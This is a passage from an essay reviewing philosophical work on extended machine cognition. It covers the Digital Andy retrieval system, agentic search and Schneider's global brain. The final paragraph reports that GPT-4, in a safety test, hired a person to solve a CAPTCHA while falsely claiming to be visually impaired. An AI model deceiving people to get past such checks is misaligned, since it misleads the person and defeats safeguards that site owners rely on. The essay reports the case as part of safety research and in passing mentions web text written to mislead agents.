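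Reinforcement learning makes the suggestion even harder to defend. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the attempts, so nobody has to write the solutions. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from human writing, so the niche still matters, but much of what the model then learns comes from its own attempts. Smart could reply that the checking software is also part of the machine's environment. But if everything engineers build around a model counts as its environment, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his view.

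### When machines write the Web

Language models now write some of the text that people post online, so machines have begun to build the niche that later machines learn from. Smart allowed for something like this when he said in a footnote that other technology, rather than people, might scaffold a machine's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists artificially generated data among the materials developers use for training.

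This may not always help. The philosopher Andy Clark, from whom Smart takes the idea of niche construction, says that the structures animals build can sometimes impede their thinking. The galaxy network shows how this could happen to machines. It never answered "four arms", so a second network trained only on the answers it ranked highest would have no examples of four-armed galaxies. The second network would also learn the mistake about black lines, and nobody could trace that mistake to a badly drawn button from the new labels alone. Researchers call the loss of rare cases through repeated training on machine output "model collapse". The danger is smaller when developers keep human data in the training set or can check the machine's output independently, as they can with many mathematical answers.

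### Unpaid digital labour

Smart asks whether technology companies should profit from unpaid "digital labour". The question is harder when people train a machine than when a system relies on their continuing help, as the bird guide does. The bird guide's users can withdraw their help by no longer answering, but people who have already trained a machine cannot, and they have little bargaining power because the machine now works without them.

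Galaxy Zoo's volunteers at least chose to take part in research, and Lintott and colleagues credited them on the first page of their article. Most people whose writing has trained language models had no choice about whether it was used.

It is also unclear how much each person should receive. Galaxy Zoo volunteers most commonly made about 30 classifications each, out of more than 40 million. Removing one such person's votes would make almost no difference to a network trained on the results, so paying people according to their individual effect would give most of them almost nothing, even though the network would have nothing to learn from without their combined votes.

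Some AI companies now pay for web text, but the money often goes to whoever controls the website. In 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit, a discussion site, for access to posts that Google could use to train AI models. The payments went to Reddit, not the users who wrote the posts.

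## Digital Andy and the paper's reception

Few researchers have cited Smart's article. In April 2026, OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, listed 13 citations, seven of them from 2018 and the latest from 2023. Crossref, which relies on the reference lists that publishers submit, listed 8. In 2017 Smart also co-wrote *The cognitive ecology of the internet* (Smart, Heersmink and Clowes, 2017), a chapter about what the Internet does for its human users, which has 59 citations in Scopus. Scopus is more selective than OpenAlex, so the real gap is probably wider. Smart had complained that philosophers neglected the corresponding question about machines, and judging by these citation counts, most of them continued to do so.

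Some of the interest the article did attract had little to do with machines. Musetti and Corsano (2018), in *The Internet Is Not a Tool*, argue that psychologists should rethink the diagnosis of Internet addiction. One usual criterion is spending more time online than intended. If the Internet is an environment people live in, it is hard to say how much use is normal, and a treatment that restricts access might also take away things people think with. Musetti and Corsano cite Smart's article once, for the idea of a cognitive ecology, and the companion chapter ten times.

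The article appears to have drawn no sustained criticism in print, but it has so few citations that this is little evidence for or against its argument. Adams, Aizawa, Dror and Harnad object to the idea of extended minds in general, and none of them was replying to Smart.

Smart has done much of the later work on the idea himself, starting with his 2018 article on human-extended machine cognition (HEMC). In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark asked whether a language model's thinking can extend beyond the model. They cite the 2018 article but not the 2017 one.

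### How Digital Andy works

Digital Andy is a system that answers questions about the philosophy of Andy Clark, who co-wrote both *The Extended Mind* and the 2025 paper. An earlier team made a similar system, DigiDan, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This further training changed the model's parameters. Digital Andy instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to fetch passages from a store of Clark's works, without changing the model's parameters.

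Smart and colleagues prepared the store in four steps:

1. They collected 58 works with Clark as first author: 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited books. After they removed notes, figures and reference lists, 979,769 words remained.
2. They cut the text into chunks, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. One version had 7,931 chunks, each a paragraph long. The other had 1,086 chunks, most of them whole sections.
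3. They used a second OpenAI model to turn each chunk into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. They put the chunks and their vectors in an online database.

When someone types a question, the Digital Andy app obtains a vector for the question in the same way. It then measures how far the question is from each chunk by adding up the squared differences between their numbers:

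$$d(q,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{1536}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th number in the question's vector and $c_i$ is the $i$-th number in the chunk's. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (1, 2) would be at distance 1 from a chunk at (1, 3) and 9 from a chunk at (4, 2), so the first chunk would rank higher.

The app takes the nearest 20 paragraphs or the nearest 5 sections and puts them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use them. It sends this prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with an instruction to answer as Andy Clark, and displays the model's answer.

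### The test

Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions and put them to the same model under four conditions. Two conditions used the database, one with paragraphs and one with sections. In the other two, the model had no database and was given either only ChatGPT's default instruction to be a helpful assistant or the instruction to answer as Clark. Separately from the 20 questions, the team also asked about Clark's cat, Lolo.

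| Condition | "What is wideware?" | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs from the database | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Sections from the database | Correct | Correct | Unaware of a cat |
| No database, default instruction | Did not know the word | Discussed the name's Germanic origins | Unaware of a cat |
| No database, told to answer as Clark | Correct | Correct | Unaware of a cat |

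("Wideware" is Clark's word for things outside the body that play a part in thinking.)

The app lists the chunks it retrieves, so the team could find out why searching by section failed on the question about Lolo the cat. One of Clark's books mentions Lolo in a single paragraph. That paragraph ranked first when the app searched paragraphs, but none of the sections it retrieved mentioned Lolo. A section's vector represents everything in the section, so one remark about a cat hardly affects it. The section version failed even though it usually gave the model more text. Five average sections total about 5,700 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), compared with about 3,100 for twenty average paragraphs.

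The team ran this small test once, in December 2023, took the first answer to each question, and informally judged the answers themselves. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a single run cannot show how reliable any of these differences are.

### The redundancy problem

At first sight, Digital Andy is a good candidate for an extended machine. It consults an outside store, and the store affects what it does next. Otto consults his notebook in a similar way, as IBM Watson did its reference works.

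Smart and colleagues anticipate the objection that a language model does not think. They suggest that anyone who holds this view can replace "cognitive" with "computational" and ask whether the model's computing extends into the database. Philosophers already apply the idea of extended machinery to things that are plainly not thought, such as the swimming of bluefin tuna. The substitution is useful and would have helped the 2017 article too. But it also makes the conclusion less surprising, because a weather app that fetches forecasts from a distant server might be an extended computer too.

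The team then raise two problems of their own. The first is that the database may be redundant. When told to answer as Clark, the model could explain wideware and Otto without the database, so it had probably learned about Clark's work in training. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because he cannot remember the address.

To test whether this matters, they change the story so that Inga, whose memory is fine, also keeps a notebook and looks up the museum in it. The notebook guides her just as Otto's guides him, and it seems arbitrary to treat the two cases differently just because she could have remembered the address. Similarly, when someone multiplies 777 by 999 on paper, the paper plays the same role even if they could have done it in their head. Redundancy therefore doesn't matter as long as the model actually uses what the app retrieves.

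Part of their evidence that it does is that the model often mentions "retrieved information", sometimes even after being told not to. They also compare answers about the Dark Room Problem, the question of why people do not sit in a dark room if, as Clark's theory of predictive processing holds, brains try to avoid surprise. The model included the connection with predictive processing when it was given sections from the database, but left it out without them.

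The cat example is better evidence than either, though the team do not use it for this purpose. The versions with and without the database used the same model and the same instruction to answer as Clark, but only the one that received the paragraph about Lolo could answer. A fuller test would be to plant false statements in the database and count how often the model repeated them. As Smart and colleagues point out, the problem arises only because they chose a famous philosopher. A database of unpublished work would avoid it.

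They also suggest that human-like AI may come from systems that make the most of their online surroundings, rather than from ever-larger models. Smart made a similar suggestion in 2017. Digital Andy gives this idea only modest support, because changing the instruction improved its answers on wideware and Otto without any retrieval.

### The agency problem

The second problem is that the language model in Digital Andy doesn't start the search. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to visit the museum, whereas in Digital Andy the app receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt, calls the model and collects the answer. Smart and colleagues say it is hard to see why the app should count as part of the model's extended machinery when one could equally say that the model is part of the app's.

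The team put a version of the problem to Digital Andy, in which someone called George looks things up on Otto's behalf. Digital Andy answered that Otto's mind could still be extended. The team accept this if George is acting on Otto's request, or watching Otto to anticipate what he needs. The app does neither for the model, so they conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system. In a footnote, they say that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them don't all agree about the agency problem.

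The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as the machine. The app is outside Digital Andy only if "Digital Andy" means the language model alone. If it means the app and the model together, the machine does start its own searches, and the database is still outside it. Smart drew this wider boundary for the bird guide, where the machine included the code that selected the questions as well as the computer vision. He argued that this machine was in control, and by the same standard Digital Andy would be too.

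It is also doubtful that remembering always starts with a decision. A smell can remind someone of a childhood kitchen when they were not trying to remember anything, and we still count the memory as theirs. One could object that the process that retrieves this memory is inside the person, whereas the app is outside the model. But the parity principle was meant to stop us from giving weight to location alone.

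### Models that start their own searches

Smart and colleagues expect newer systems to avoid the agency problem. In a method called active RAG, the model produces a first response, and the probabilities it assigned to its words serve as a measure of confidence. Low confidence triggers a search, and the model answers again using the results. This also reduces the redundancy, because the search happens only when the model's internal memory seems likely to be inadequate. More generally, "agentic" models can use search engines and other services without being explicitly told to. ChatGPT could already search the Web in this way when the paper came out.

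In the agents of 2025 and 2026, a model typically writes a request for a search, and ordinary software carries out the search and adds the results to the model's prompt. The model can read the results, decide they are not good enough, and write another request. The software is still an intermediary, but it now has the role of a George who does what Otto asks. By the team's own reasoning, that is enough, so the agency problem largely disappears for these agents, even if "the machine" means only the language model.

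Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, while an agent usually searches because a user gave it a task. Whether the agent wants anything is part of the older dispute about machine minds. The answer does not affect the claim about extended computing, which requires only that the model's own processing leads to the search.

An agent's web search might still fail two of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, automatic trust and past acceptance. The pages an agent finds are often new to it, and some contain errors or text meant to mislead it, so a well-designed agent should not trust them automatically. Some agents also save notes to a file during a long task and read them back later. These notes fit the conditions more closely, because the agent wrote them and has reason to rely on them.

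In Smart's original idea, people extend the machine. The 2025 paper is also about extended machines, but the outside part of Digital Andy is a database. Clark wrote the texts in it, but he had finished long before anyone asked Digital Andy a question, so he is an influence on the system rather than part of it, like people who create the links that PageRank uses.

### Recent work on AI and extended minds

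Clark once held that human thinking may spread into the world but still has a living organism at its centre. Smart quotes and challenges this view in his 2017 review of extended cognition and the Internet. Clark's co-authorship of a paper about extended language models is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, because he contributed reviewing, editing and feedback, and the paper does not identify which of its authors disagree about agency.

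Most other recent work keeps a person at the centre. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, describes language models as part of the "extended cognitive ecology of human life". Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that AI should count as part of a person's self. They think making AI safe would then require designers to consider the person and the AI as one system, instead of only restricting the AI. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) also focuses on people when it considers harms, using the same family of theories to explain delusions that people develop together with chatbots.

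Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chatbots fit the old theory badly. They imagine someone who cannot find the word to describe a philosopher's writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it to finish the sentence. Generative AI can now make such suggestions constantly. A notebook only stores what its owner puts in it, whereas these systems produce new material, which makes it less clear whose thought the result is. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo propose a new category for this, between what a person intends and what a tool adds. The category still describes human thinking, though their observation that ideas now have two sources could equally be a reason to ask about the machine's side.

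Trust raises a different difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which cites the Digital Andy paper, notes that Otto does not check his notebook, whereas people should check what a language model tells them. A person who uses a model well therefore does not meet one of the original conditions, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the model as "consulted, not extended". The same difficulty arises when an agent uses web pages.

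Barack and Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which came before most of these papers, is an exception to the human-centred pattern. It defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argues that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, because an agent's performance generally changes when its context does. The context can include tools, language and other agents, and the claim covers AI systems as well as people and animals. This would support Smart's emphasis on the environment, but the inference is open to doubt, because a disposition can belong to one thing and still need the right surroundings to show itself. Sugar, for example, dissolves in water but not in oil, yet we call the sugar soluble, not the sugar and water together.

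### Schneider's global brain

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, comes closer than most of these writers to Smart's picture of people as parts of a machine. She argues that some AI systems will become "hyperintelligent", that one or more of them will grow into a worldwide network of connected services, and that people who exchange information with such a network become part of a global brain. Hyperintelligent systems include "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some ways but have serious weaknesses in others, and Schneider thinks language models already qualify. She is less sure that a global brain already exists, but if it does not, she expects one within five to ten years.

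Schneider defines a node as anything that supplies the system with sensory input or computes something for it. A camera that films a beach only sends information, but a person on social media also receives it, because what they click on affects what the service shows them, and that affects what they click on next. She calls a two-way node like this a "d-node", for "dynamical". The distinction resembles the one between the bird guide's user and the people who made the links that PageRank used.

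Schneider's standard is easier to meet than Smart's, which requires a person to do some of the cognitive work. Someone who scrolls through videos is a d-node, but it is hard to name a problem they help solve, other than which video to show them next. A person can also be part of a network without being part of what realizes its thinking, just as a passenger is part of a transport system without helping to move the train.

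Schneider asks the usual question about the extended mind, whether the network extends the person, but not whether the person extends the machine. She feels that using a laptop is not enough to extend the person, though a brain implant could be, because it could exchange information with the brain much as the brain's own regions do. A critic could say that if the laptop connection is too loose for the network to extend the person, it is also too loose for the person to extend the machine. Smart could answer that a program may need much less from a person than a brain needs from its parts. The bird guide, for example, works with only a click every few seconds.

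Schneider also adds to Smart's ethical worries. Services from different companies share data and components, and some networks may be secret, so people may be unable to find out which systems they belong to or where those systems end. If they become part of a process they would consider unethical, as Smart feared, they might never learn enough about it to object.

One of her examples fits HEMC better than anything in Digital Andy. In a safety test, GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and claimed to be visually impaired. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, but the person still did a piece of visual recognition that the model needed. The person had no interest of their own in the answer and did not know they were working for a machine.
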